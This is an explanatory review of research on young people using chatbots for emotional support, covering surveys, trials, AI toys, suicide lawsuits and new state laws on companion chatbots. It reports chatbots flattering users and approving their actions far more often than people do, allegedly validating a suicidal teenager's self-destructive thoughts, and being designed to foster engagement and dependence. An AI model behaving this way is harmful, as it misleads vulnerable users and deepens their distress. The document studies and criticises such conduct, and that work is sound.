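Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues published a survey of this kind in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2026. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, with an average age of about 13, filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these students, 21% had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationship advice. The share was 34% among gender-diverse students, 27% among girls and 14% among boys, according to Medimap.

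Among students who had sought emotional support from a chatbot, 57.7% met the study's threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. Such problems were therefore about twice as common in the first group (prevalence ratio 1.98). Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.91 to 2.04 for this ratio, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the students, serious problems were only 26% more common among those who had sought support.

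Adjustment means comparing students who are alike in other respects. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 300 are lonely. The lonely students are more likely to have serious emotional problems and to confide in chatbots, but confiding has no effect on anyone.

| | Lonely students with serious problems | Other students with serious problems | All students with serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
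| Confide in a chatbot | 90 of 150 (60%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 104 of 220 (47%) |
| Don't confide in a chatbot | 90 of 150 (60%) | 126 of 630 (20%) | 216 of 780 (28%) |

In the last column, serious problems are 1.7 times as common among students who confide in a chatbot as among those who don't. But lonely students are more likely than others to have serious problems, and within each group the rate is the same whether or not students confide in a chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness would therefore bring the ratio down to 1.

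Bonnesen and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for several factors at once, including demographic differences, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and "mattering", the sense that other people value you. The excess fell from 98% to 26% after adjustment, so about three quarters of the raw difference was associated with these factors.

The remaining 26% isn't an estimate of the harm that chatbots do, because it could be too high or too low. A factor missing from the model, such as a violent home, might cause emotional problems and also lead students to confide in chatbots, which would make the figure too high. If chatbots made some students lonelier and the loneliness then caused emotional problems, comparing equally lonely students would hide that harm and make the figure too low.

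Adjustment also can't show whether the chatbot use or the emotional problems came first, because the students reported both in the same survey. The question about chatbots was specifically about emotional support, which people seldom want when they feel fine. The White Hatter's *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, an article from a Canadian group that gives talks on technology to parents and students, compares this to finding more sick people in hospital waiting rooms than in coffee shops. Most of the sick people in a waiting room were sick before they arrived.

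The results for schoolwork fit this interpretation. Students who used AI more for school had somewhat more emotional problems, but this link was much weaker than the one for emotional support. If talking with a chatbot caused most of these problems, the two links should be more similar. However, the survey can't rule out that chatbots do harm specifically in emotional conversations.

Bonnesen suggests that seeking emotional support from AI may be a sign that a young person needs more human support. Adults who relied on this sign alone would miss most of the students in difficulty. The published percentages imply that about 14,000 of the students, or 35%, met the threshold for serious problems, and roughly two thirds of them had not turned to a chatbot for support. However, 35% is high for problems that the researchers describe as clinical-level, so the threshold probably includes many students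 whom a clinician would not diagnose with a disorder.

### Who asks for help, and whether they find it useful

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly. In a comparable survey by the same team a year earlier, the share who had asked for such advice was 13.1%, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026).

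Most of those who had sought advice (63.3%) had told nobody about it. Friends were the most likely to know (28.0%), followed by trusted adults such as parents, teachers or doctors (16.4%). A doctor treating a depressed 16-year-old may therefore not know that she also gets advice from ChatGPT, or what that advice is.

Of the participants who had sought advice from chatbots, 91.7% rated it as somewhat or very helpful. This suggests that young people value the advice, but doesn't show that it improved their mental health. McBain and colleagues point out that the ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users say. A teenager who is furious with her father may find it helpful to be told she is right without being any better off the next day. The researchers didn't ask which chatbots participants used or what advice they received. Only about 200 participants had sought advice,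 and about 42% of those invited didn't complete the survey.

Young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.9 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. This fits the explanation that distress leads people to seek help wherever they can find it. It also suggests that chatbots often supplement professional care instead of replacing it. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports the same pattern in England. Nearly 3% of the adolescents in that survey had used chatbots for mental health support, far fewer than in Ontario or the United States, but such estimates depend heavily on wording. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend has sought emotional support by the Ontario definition, but might not describe it as mental health support.

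Averages can hide a smaller group whose use is more troubling. Surgo Health, which is building an AI platform for studying people's behaviour, surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that the company classed 9% of those who used AI as "emotionally entangled superusers". A fifth of the sample used no AI, so this group probably had about 100 people. Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely as others to belong to it. Young people with strong support from family, school and community tended to use AI for practical purposes and reported fewer drawbacks for their mental health.

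These results are consistent with all three explanations. Bullying may drive a boy to a chatbot, and it may also make him unhappy whether or not he uses one. If Surgo Health partly used emotional need to decide who belonged in the group, that definition would itself produce some of the link with bullying.

In the Surgo survey, by contrast, about half of the young people who used AI were neutral or negative about the mental health support they got from it, especially if they used it in place of professional care. When young people consulted a chatbot because they were struggling, it failed to suggest professional help 41% of the time. One participant complained, "It just tells me what I want to hear." McBain's figure of 91.7% may be higher because "somewhat helpful", one of the answer options, is a low bar, or because the Surgo sample included older participants.

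NPR reports that in the JED Foundation's survey of American students, those who used AI when they were in emotional distress had worse wellbeing and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide in the past. Some of those thoughts and attempts may have occurred before the student ever used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who heads research at the foundation, said the data don't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether students in distress turn to AI.

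### Following the same people over time

Surveys that are repeated with the same children can at least show whether chatbot use came before a rise in distress, but such research on adolescents is at an early stage. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI for help, and that using it may make their difficulties worse. Her own team's study of middle school students was still awaiting publication in October 2026. Researchers at Arizona State University are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

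Research on general internet use gives some idea of what such studies might find. *Exploring the dynamic interactions between internet addiction, anxiety, and loneliness in adolescents* measured all three at two points in time. Adolescents with higher internet addiction scores at the first point were more anxious and lonelier at the second, even after accounting for their initial anxiety and loneliness. This is better evidence of harm than a single survey, but trouble at home that began before the first measurement and then got worse could produce the same result. "Internet addiction" also covers everything from games to video, so the finding may not apply to a nightly talk with a chatbot.

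The most relevant study of chatbots themselves is *Living with AI Companions*, which linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. It followed adult American users of Character.AI, half of them aged 26 or younger, for about a year. People who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing at that time, but how intensively they used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Low wellbeing could also have led to heavier use. Time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link, but the researchers also measured that only at the second survey.

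The link was also very weak. For people whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, continued use predicted wellbeing only 0.03 standard deviations lower. Of the 1,182 participants, 63% didn't return for the second survey, and heavier users and happier people were the most likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but this can't establish how wellbeing changed among those who left.

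Better records of chatbot use would also help. In Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), Maheux calls for studies that follow young people over time and combine their own accounts with data on what they do. A researcher who knew that a girl's late-night chatbot sessions began in March and her low mood in May could rule out the low mood as the reason the sessions began.

### Experiments with adults

In an experiment, chance decides who gets which chatbot, so the groups should be about equally distressed at the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The widely reported finding that the heaviest users of ChatGPT did worst did not come from comparing the trial's randomly assigned groups.

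The 981 participants, whose average age was 40, agreed to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to type to it, speak with it in a neutral voice mode or speak with it in a more expressive one. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. But they chose how much longer than five minutes to chat.

| Comparison | What decided who was in which group | Result after four weeks |
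|---|---|---|
| Speaking or typing | Chance | Those who spoke were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot |
| Personal topics or a free choice | Chance | Those with personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | The participants | Those who chatted longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent |
| End of the trial or its start | Nothing, since everyone had a chatbot | People were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less |

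The differences in loneliness between the randomly assigned groups were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They are also less reliable than they look, because Fang and colleagues compared people who had chatted for equal lengths of time, and the type of chatbot affected how long people chatted. The average was 4.35 minutes a day for typing and 6.16 for the expressive voice. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual than someone who talked for ten, so matching people on time can bring back some of the differences between the groups that random assignment had removed. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer each day.

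Heavier use may not have caused the greater loneliness, because the two were only correlated. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, so the correlation isn't simply due to lonelier people chatting more from the first day. But a man whose partner left him in the second week could have become lonelier and also begun to chat more. The overall fall in loneliness doesn't prove a benefit either, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

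Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for an average of only about five minutes a day, so the results tell us little about a teenager who talks to a character for three hours. Voice and topic made little difference to these adults over a month, but the trial did not establish whether using ChatGPT at all did them good or harm.

To find that out, researchers need a comparison group that does something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had one, which played word games. But the study lasted only three weeks and had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could easily have missed modest effects on wellbeing.

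A larger trial, described in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students, aged 18 to 35, to 12 weeks with an emotional support chatbot called Kai, to in-person group therapy or to a waiting list. Students who used Kai improved modestly more than both other groups in anxiety, life satisfaction and wellbeing, and the differences remained three months later. Their depression improved more than that of the waiting-list group, but not more than that of the therapy group. Kai showed no benefit for symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

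Because the students were already distressed and were randomly assigned to their groups, neither their earlier distress nor a third factor can easily account for the difference. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can help some distressed young adults, but it is limited because the students rated themselves and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up. The students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing, which may have exaggerated Kai's advantage over the waiting list, but this doesn't explain why Kai did better than group therapy. The trial also can't show how a companion app affects a 14-year-old. Kai's makers designed it to relieve distress, while a company that designs a character to increase engagement may benefit when users keep coming back upset.

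*Living with AI Companions* cites studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and made people feel heard, and others that link them with greater loneliness. These findings need not conflict, because a conversation can cheer up a lonely student for an evening even if she still eats lunch alone. Lonely people also seem more likely to choose companion chatbots. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 90% of student Replika users reported loneliness, compared with 53% of similar students.

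Kirk and colleagues also tested relational style in a randomised trial and found that warm chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended. Because participants were assigned to chatbots at random, the warmth almost certainly caused the sadness. But sadness at a goodbye is different from a lasting loss of wellbeing, and these participants were also adults. Whether warm chatbots cause lasting harm is a more pressing question for adolescents, because those who preferred a relational chatbot in the study by Kim and colleagues were also more stressed and anxious.

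### Sleep

Chatbots might also affect children's mood by keeping them up at night. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (Nagata, Memon and colleagues, 2026) lists lost sleep as a possible risk and reduced loneliness as a possible benefit, but it is an opinion article without new data.

The evidence on social media is more developed. *Navigating the Algorithm* describes a study that followed 2,350 adolescents. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day became more depressed and anxious over time, and sleeping less and taking longer to fall asleep accounted for part of the link. It is still uncertain whether the social media use or the poor sleep came first, because an adolescent who can't sleep may pick up the phone to pass the time.

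Few children seem to spend close to three hours a day with a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* used records from a parental monitoring app, so it didn't depend on children's memories. The median time in AI apps was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, while the heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes. Families who pay for monitoring software may not be typical, but if these figures are roughly right, most children don't use AI apps long enough to lose sleep. For the heaviest users, the time of day probably matters more than the total, because 40 minutes of use may reduce sleep considerably at midnight but not after school.

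### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had been using Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that she accused a Character.AI chatbot of drawing her son into a harmful relationship. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar suits.

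In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle these cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. If they settle, no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and their central allegation is that his death resulted from ChatGPT's design rather than a malfunction. In a passage quoted by the newspaper group CNHI, they argue that the company built ChatGPT "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed", including his most self-destructive thoughts.

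A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with 12 others in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). This lets one court handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Most of the cases concern adults. Of the eight that lawyers described when requesting coordination, two involve minors, Raine and a 17-year-old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August the court was still appointing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

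Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other American states filed their own suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. OpenAI has admitted that some versions of ChatGPT were too sycophantic, which supports the states' description of the chatbot's behaviour. The states would still have to prove the company's intent, and families would have to prove that the behaviour harmed a particular person.

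One clear record of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager is enough to establish that the product can fail dangerously. Lawsuits don't establish how often this happens, because they come from families who have suffered a loss. When a chatbot urges a girl to tell her mother how she feels and she does, she has no reason to sue, so her conversation never reaches a court.

A conversation with a chatbot before a death does not show that the chatbot caused it. About a fifth of young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Even if the advice had no effect, at least a fifth of young Americans who die by suicide would probably have asked for it too, since distressed young people seem to ask more often. What the chatbot wrote is much better evidence than the fact that a conversation took place. To estimate how often chatbots fail distressed minors, independent researchers would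 need a random sample of these minors' conversations from the companies that hold the records, including the many conversations in which nothing went wrong.

Chatbot replies that encourage suicide would matter even if they were very rare. McBain and colleagues' survey implies that about 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If one in 100,000 of them received such a reply, that would be 82 young people.

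## Effects on social development

A chatbot may cheer a girl up after a quarrel with her best friend, but she still has to face the friend at school the next day. Whether that goes well depends on skills that children learn mainly by dealing with one another.

### How children learn to get along

Much of this learning happens in play. Suppose two six-year-olds are building a den, and one wants it to be a shop while the other wants a spaceship. If neither gives way, the game ends, so both have a reason to listen, take turns or offer a compromise. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that children practise cooperating and taking another person's perspective as they negotiate rules, roles and stories with playmates. Children also break rules and have pretend fights, which teaches them how far they can go.

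Disagreement becomes harder to recognize as children get older. A friend who says "fine" may be content or furious, and only her voice and face show which. To repair a quarrel, a child has to notice that the friend is hurt, accept some of the blame and perhaps wait a day for an answer. The child also has to learn that a friend can turn down an invitation without ending the friendship.

Mistakes made while learning these skills can have serious consequences, especially in group chats, which lack tone of voice and keep a record of every message. Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Lilo*, surveyed 26 Israeli children aged 9 to 11 who used WhatsApp with classmates. In the previous six months, nine had received insulting replies and five had been removed from a group against their will.

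The Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* argues that adolescents learn to handle different kinds of relationships by belonging to varied social settings, and that they have fewer chances to do so as those settings disappear.

### Three hypotheses

Chatbots could affect children's social learning in at least three ways. One hypothesis is displacement, meaning that time with a chatbot replaces contact with people. The other two concern what children learn from the chatbot itself.

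| Hypothesis | Reasoning | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A child has limited time and a limited number of things to confide | Children who start using a chatbot see and talk to friends less than before | A year-long study of adults, and teenagers' own reports at one moment |
| Altered expectations | A chatbot nearly always agrees, so friends seem difficult by comparison | Children become less tolerant of disagreement and less willing to make up | Related experiments with adults, but only theory for children |
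| Practice | Rehearsing a hard conversation makes the real one easier | Children handle real conflicts better and may seek more contact | Small studies of children using programs built for training |

Different hypotheses could be true of different children. The displacement and practice hypotheses predict opposite changes in the time children spend with friends, so researchers could compare them by measuring that time before and after children start using a chatbot. No published study of children appears to have done this. Children's expectations of their friends could also change even if the time they spend together doesn't. For example, a boy may see his friends every day and still become less patient with them.

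### Time with other people

The closest study, *Living with AI Companions*, is of adult Character.AI users. Those whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at the end of the year spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. But the study measured in-person time only once, so it can't show that this time fell, and people may have used chatbots more because they had little company.

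The study suggests that companionship can grow out of other uses. Of the 331 people who still used chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217, based on a language model's classification of their short descriptions. A boy who starts with role-play games might likewise end up confiding in a character, though the people in this study were adults.

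Teenagers' reports come closer to showing displacement among minors. Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people. But if a teenager would otherwise have kept a worry to himself, telling an AI about it didn't replace a conversation with a friend. Adolescents also still usually turn to people for help with romantic problems. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports that 74% turn to friends and 69% to parents.

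Better evidence may come from the Arizona State University study of teenage couples. According to ASU News, the researchers will collect data from the teenagers' phones, which could show whether they message their partners less as they use chatbots more.

### Taking relationship problems to a chatbot

Thao Ha, the psychologist leading that study, and her colleagues described their concerns in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Two of her co-authors are high school students, aged 16 and 17. The commentary illustrates its argument with teenagers' remarks but does not test whether chatbots have the effects it describes.

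Ha and colleagues argue that adolescents learn to manage emotions, resolve conflicts and set boundaries through emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family. A teenager who takes a problem to a chatbot may avoid the difficult conversation and miss that practice, which the paper calls "relational displacement". Relationship skills also help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to the paper, so missing the practice could affect mental health as well as individual friendships.

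Ha and colleagues' second concern is "maladaptive relational learning", a version of altered expectations. Chatbots answer at once and often validate the user, which may reinforce teenagers' rigid ideas about relationships and lead them to expect the same treatment from friends and partners. The researchers suggest that this could eventually make young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

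Many teenagers consult chatbots about relationships. ASU News cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation, in which 42% had used them for friendship-related purposes and 19% for romantic relationships. How much this matters depends largely on what they do next. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology and then sends it has still dealt with her friend, perhaps better than she would have alone. If she only asks whether she was right, gets a yes and lets the matter drop, she has missed the kind of practice that Ha and colleagues worry teenagers will lose. The commentary doesn't establish which is more common. The suggested link to dating violence is even more speculative, because it depends on several steps that nobody has tested with chatbots.

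Ha and colleagues also see benefits, particularly for teenagers who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQ, or have little access to counselling. They would like chatbots to help teenagers reflect and then direct them back to other people.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a chatbot tells people they are in the right. It first reports that 11 language models approved of users' actions and plans 49% more often than people did.

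That figure seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. For general requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time and the gap was 48 points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the gap was 51 points. The researchers chose posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models also approved of 47% of statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents.

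These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more or less sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, a live chat, people recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unjustified. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives an average age of 35.6 for this experiment. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were in the group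 that received approval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

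People who received approving replies were less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28%, 21% and 10% lower in relative terms. The effect was smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those than any chatbot did. People who received approving replies were nevertheless 13% more willing to use the AI again in both the first experiment and the live chat.

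Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between the groups is good evidence of an effect. But the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have arisen because the disapproving replies made people more apologetic, rather than because the approving ones made them less so. The ratings also measured only people's intentions, immediately after they read the replies. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. The letters are closer to real behaviour, although nobody received them.

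Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether an AI or a person had written the reply changed people's judgements of the conflict. Making a chatbot sound less friendly, or reminding users that it is a machine, may therefore do little to prevent this effect. Approving replies were also less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, which people often need to hear about after a quarrel.

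Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with children. Children might be more easily swayed than adults because they are still learning when an apology is due, or less affected because they soon hear opinions from friends, siblings and teachers too. The experiments also tested only part of the altered-expectations hypothesis. They measured how people judged their own behaviour, but not whether other people came to seem less agreeable. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning teenagers a flattering or a more candid chatbot for a month, then asking friends how well each teenager copes with disagreement.

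### Play with AI toys

The main evidence on younger children comes from watching them play. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with Curio's plush toy Gabbo at children's centres in London. The children came from disadvantaged areas and had not used such a toy before. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the play sessions, gives their ages as three to five.

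Gabbo often responded badly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may tell a toy how they feel instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either.

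Gabbo also responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open it and changed the subject. When another child told the toy that it was time to go to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep, Spichak (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. A playmate might have pretended to unwrap the present or complained about bedtime, and either response would have helped the child continue the game.

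Children wanted to include other people in their games, but the toy Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and kept talking when a child interrupted. Several children became visibly frustrated. Others hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. Goodacre notes that this affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination.

Older children had similar trouble with turn-taking. Dangol and colleagues observed eight children aged 6 to 11 with Gabbo and two other Curio toys in two sessions in October 2025. To end a conversation, a child had to say "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed" and other variations, and later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children repeated themselves, raised their voices and went from polite requests to orders. One group shook a toy and banged on its head.

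Two boys tried to interrupt their toy by telling it that it was under arrest. When that failed, they stopped trying to interrupt and asked for a joke, which it could tell. The toy was difficult to talk with, and only the boys adapted. The children did better with one another. When a boy said his group knew three things about their toy, a girl corrected him and added a fourth, that it didn't know who Taylor Swift was.

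A toy that talks over a child and won't play pretend is less agreeable than most five-year-olds, so these observations don't fit the usual account of altered expectations, which assumes that the machine is more agreeable than people. Such a toy might instead teach a child to give orders, or the child might just stop playing with it. Better speech recognition and newer models could remove many of these faults, and toys might then become agreeable enough for the usual account to apply.

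The Cambridge researchers kept their study small so they could watch each child closely. Neither team measured social skills before and after months of play, so the observations can show where play broke down but not whether playing with the toys changed how the children got on with others. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of generative AI toys designed for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence on how the toys affect development.

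### Rehearsing with a machine

The practice hypothesis has the most direct evidence in children, mostly from programs designed to teach a particular skill. Before language models, researchers used NAO, a small humanoid robot, in therapy for autistic children. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial that randomly assigned 73 children to a behavioural therapy, the same therapy with the robot, or standard treatment. Social communication improved most in the group with the robot. Because the robot was used only as part of therapy, the trial doesn't show what effect the robot would have by itself.

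Noora, a program from Stanford University, lets autistic people practise responding with empathy to statements by a chatbot. Stanford University (2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 participants, in which half were asked to complete ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the other half waited. PsyPost gives the participants' ages as 11 to 35. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that those who practised became significantly better at responding with empathy. With about 15 people in each group and such a wide age range, the trial can't show how much the youngest participants benefited.

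The same review describes a trial in which children with ADHD read with a chatbot that discussed the story with them. The children had fewer impulsive outbursts and cooperated more with their parents, and the chatbot did as well as professional social workers. The trial is relevant to the practice hypothesis because the children's behavior changed with people, not only with the chatbot.

There is less evidence on social anxiety. In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, Wang and Hong (2026) had 19 people with symptoms of social anxiety try a program that writes personalised scenes for them to imagine, a standard exercise in anxiety therapy. The program helped them prepare for situations they feared, but the study tested whether the approach was feasible and was not a trial of social skills.

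Elbaum and colleagues studied children without a diagnosis. Their program, Lilo, looks like WhatsApp and places a child in an argument between two AI characters. One, Sagi, is holding a "boys only" birthday party and refuses to invite the other, his friend Reut. As the child tries to help, a mentor character uses the colours of a traffic light to suggest stopping, thinking about the other side or carrying on.

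The 28 children, aged 9 to 11, each had one session, averaging about 18 minutes. Among the 26 who completed both surveys, confidence in coping with unpleasant messages rose from 4.85 to 5.77 on a seven-point scale, and confidence in responding when another child was the target rose from 4.58 to 5.38. But the ways they said they would respond hardly changed, and they did not find unpleasant behaviour significantly easier to recognise.

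The children's greater confidence doesn't show that they handled quarrels better, because nobody checked what happened in their real group chats. The study also had no comparison group, and an experimenter who had watched the session read the confidence questions aloud, so some children may have given the answers they thought she wanted. The most relevant test, described by Elbaum and colleagues, was with adults. Those who had practised simulated conflicts with a program called Rehearsal used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than those who had only received teaching materials.

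Children may not readily use what they rehearse with chatbots when they talk to people. Elbaum and colleagues cite earlier research in which children quickly learned conversational routines from a machine but decided from the context whether to use them with people. That would limit the benefits of practice, but it might also protect children from the bad habits that critics expect them to learn from chatbots.

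These results provide little evidence about companion apps, which aren't designed to teach social skills. Sagi is useful for practice because its designers made it resist compromise. A companion that gives in whenever a child is annoyed gives the child no practice in accepting a friend's refusal.

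## Rules and design changes meant to limit habitual use

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots without waiting for long-term studies of children. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the first comprehensive state law on minors' use of them, took effect in January 2026. Washington's governor signed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Oregon enacted *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) a week later. The table compares what the three laws require for minors.

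| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Whom the company must treat as a minor | Users it knows are under 18 | Users it knows or has reason to believe are under 18 | Users it knows are under 18, and users of chatbots directed to minors |
| Repeated notice that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours | Every three hours | At the start and every hour |
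| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours | Every three hours | None |
| Rewards meant to increase use | No rule | Banned | No general ban, but covers excessive praise |
| Guilt or distress when the user wants to leave | No rule | Banned | Banned |

Companies have to take reasonable measures to prevent the behaviour, which is slightly weaker than a ban, so a single reply of this kind doesn't necessarily break the law. In California and Oregon, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's law works through the state's Consumer Protection Act and doesn't set an amount per violation.

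Children mostly use assistants such as ChatGPT, so it matters whether these laws cover assistants as well as companion chatbots such as Character.AI. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck (2026) notes that the California and Washington definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, so they may include tutors and assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue.

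AI toys are another uncertain case. Washington exempts voice assistants only if they don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses, so a plush toy that chats with a child every day is probably covered. Oregon's exemption for stand-alone voice assistants has no such condition, and a toy maker might try to use it.

### Telling users that it is a machine

Washington has the strictest disclosure rules. Companies must give adults a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, and they must give minors one every hour. They must also try to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice.

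Reminders that a chatbot isn't a person are meant to make a child feel less attached to the character and find it easier to leave. They may work for some younger children, since those who heard from a robot that it lacked human psychological capacities felt less close to it. Most teenagers probably know already. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. One writer knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Knowing the facts therefore doesn't always stop a person from feeling obliged to a machine. The researchers searched for words linked to attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common such guilt is.

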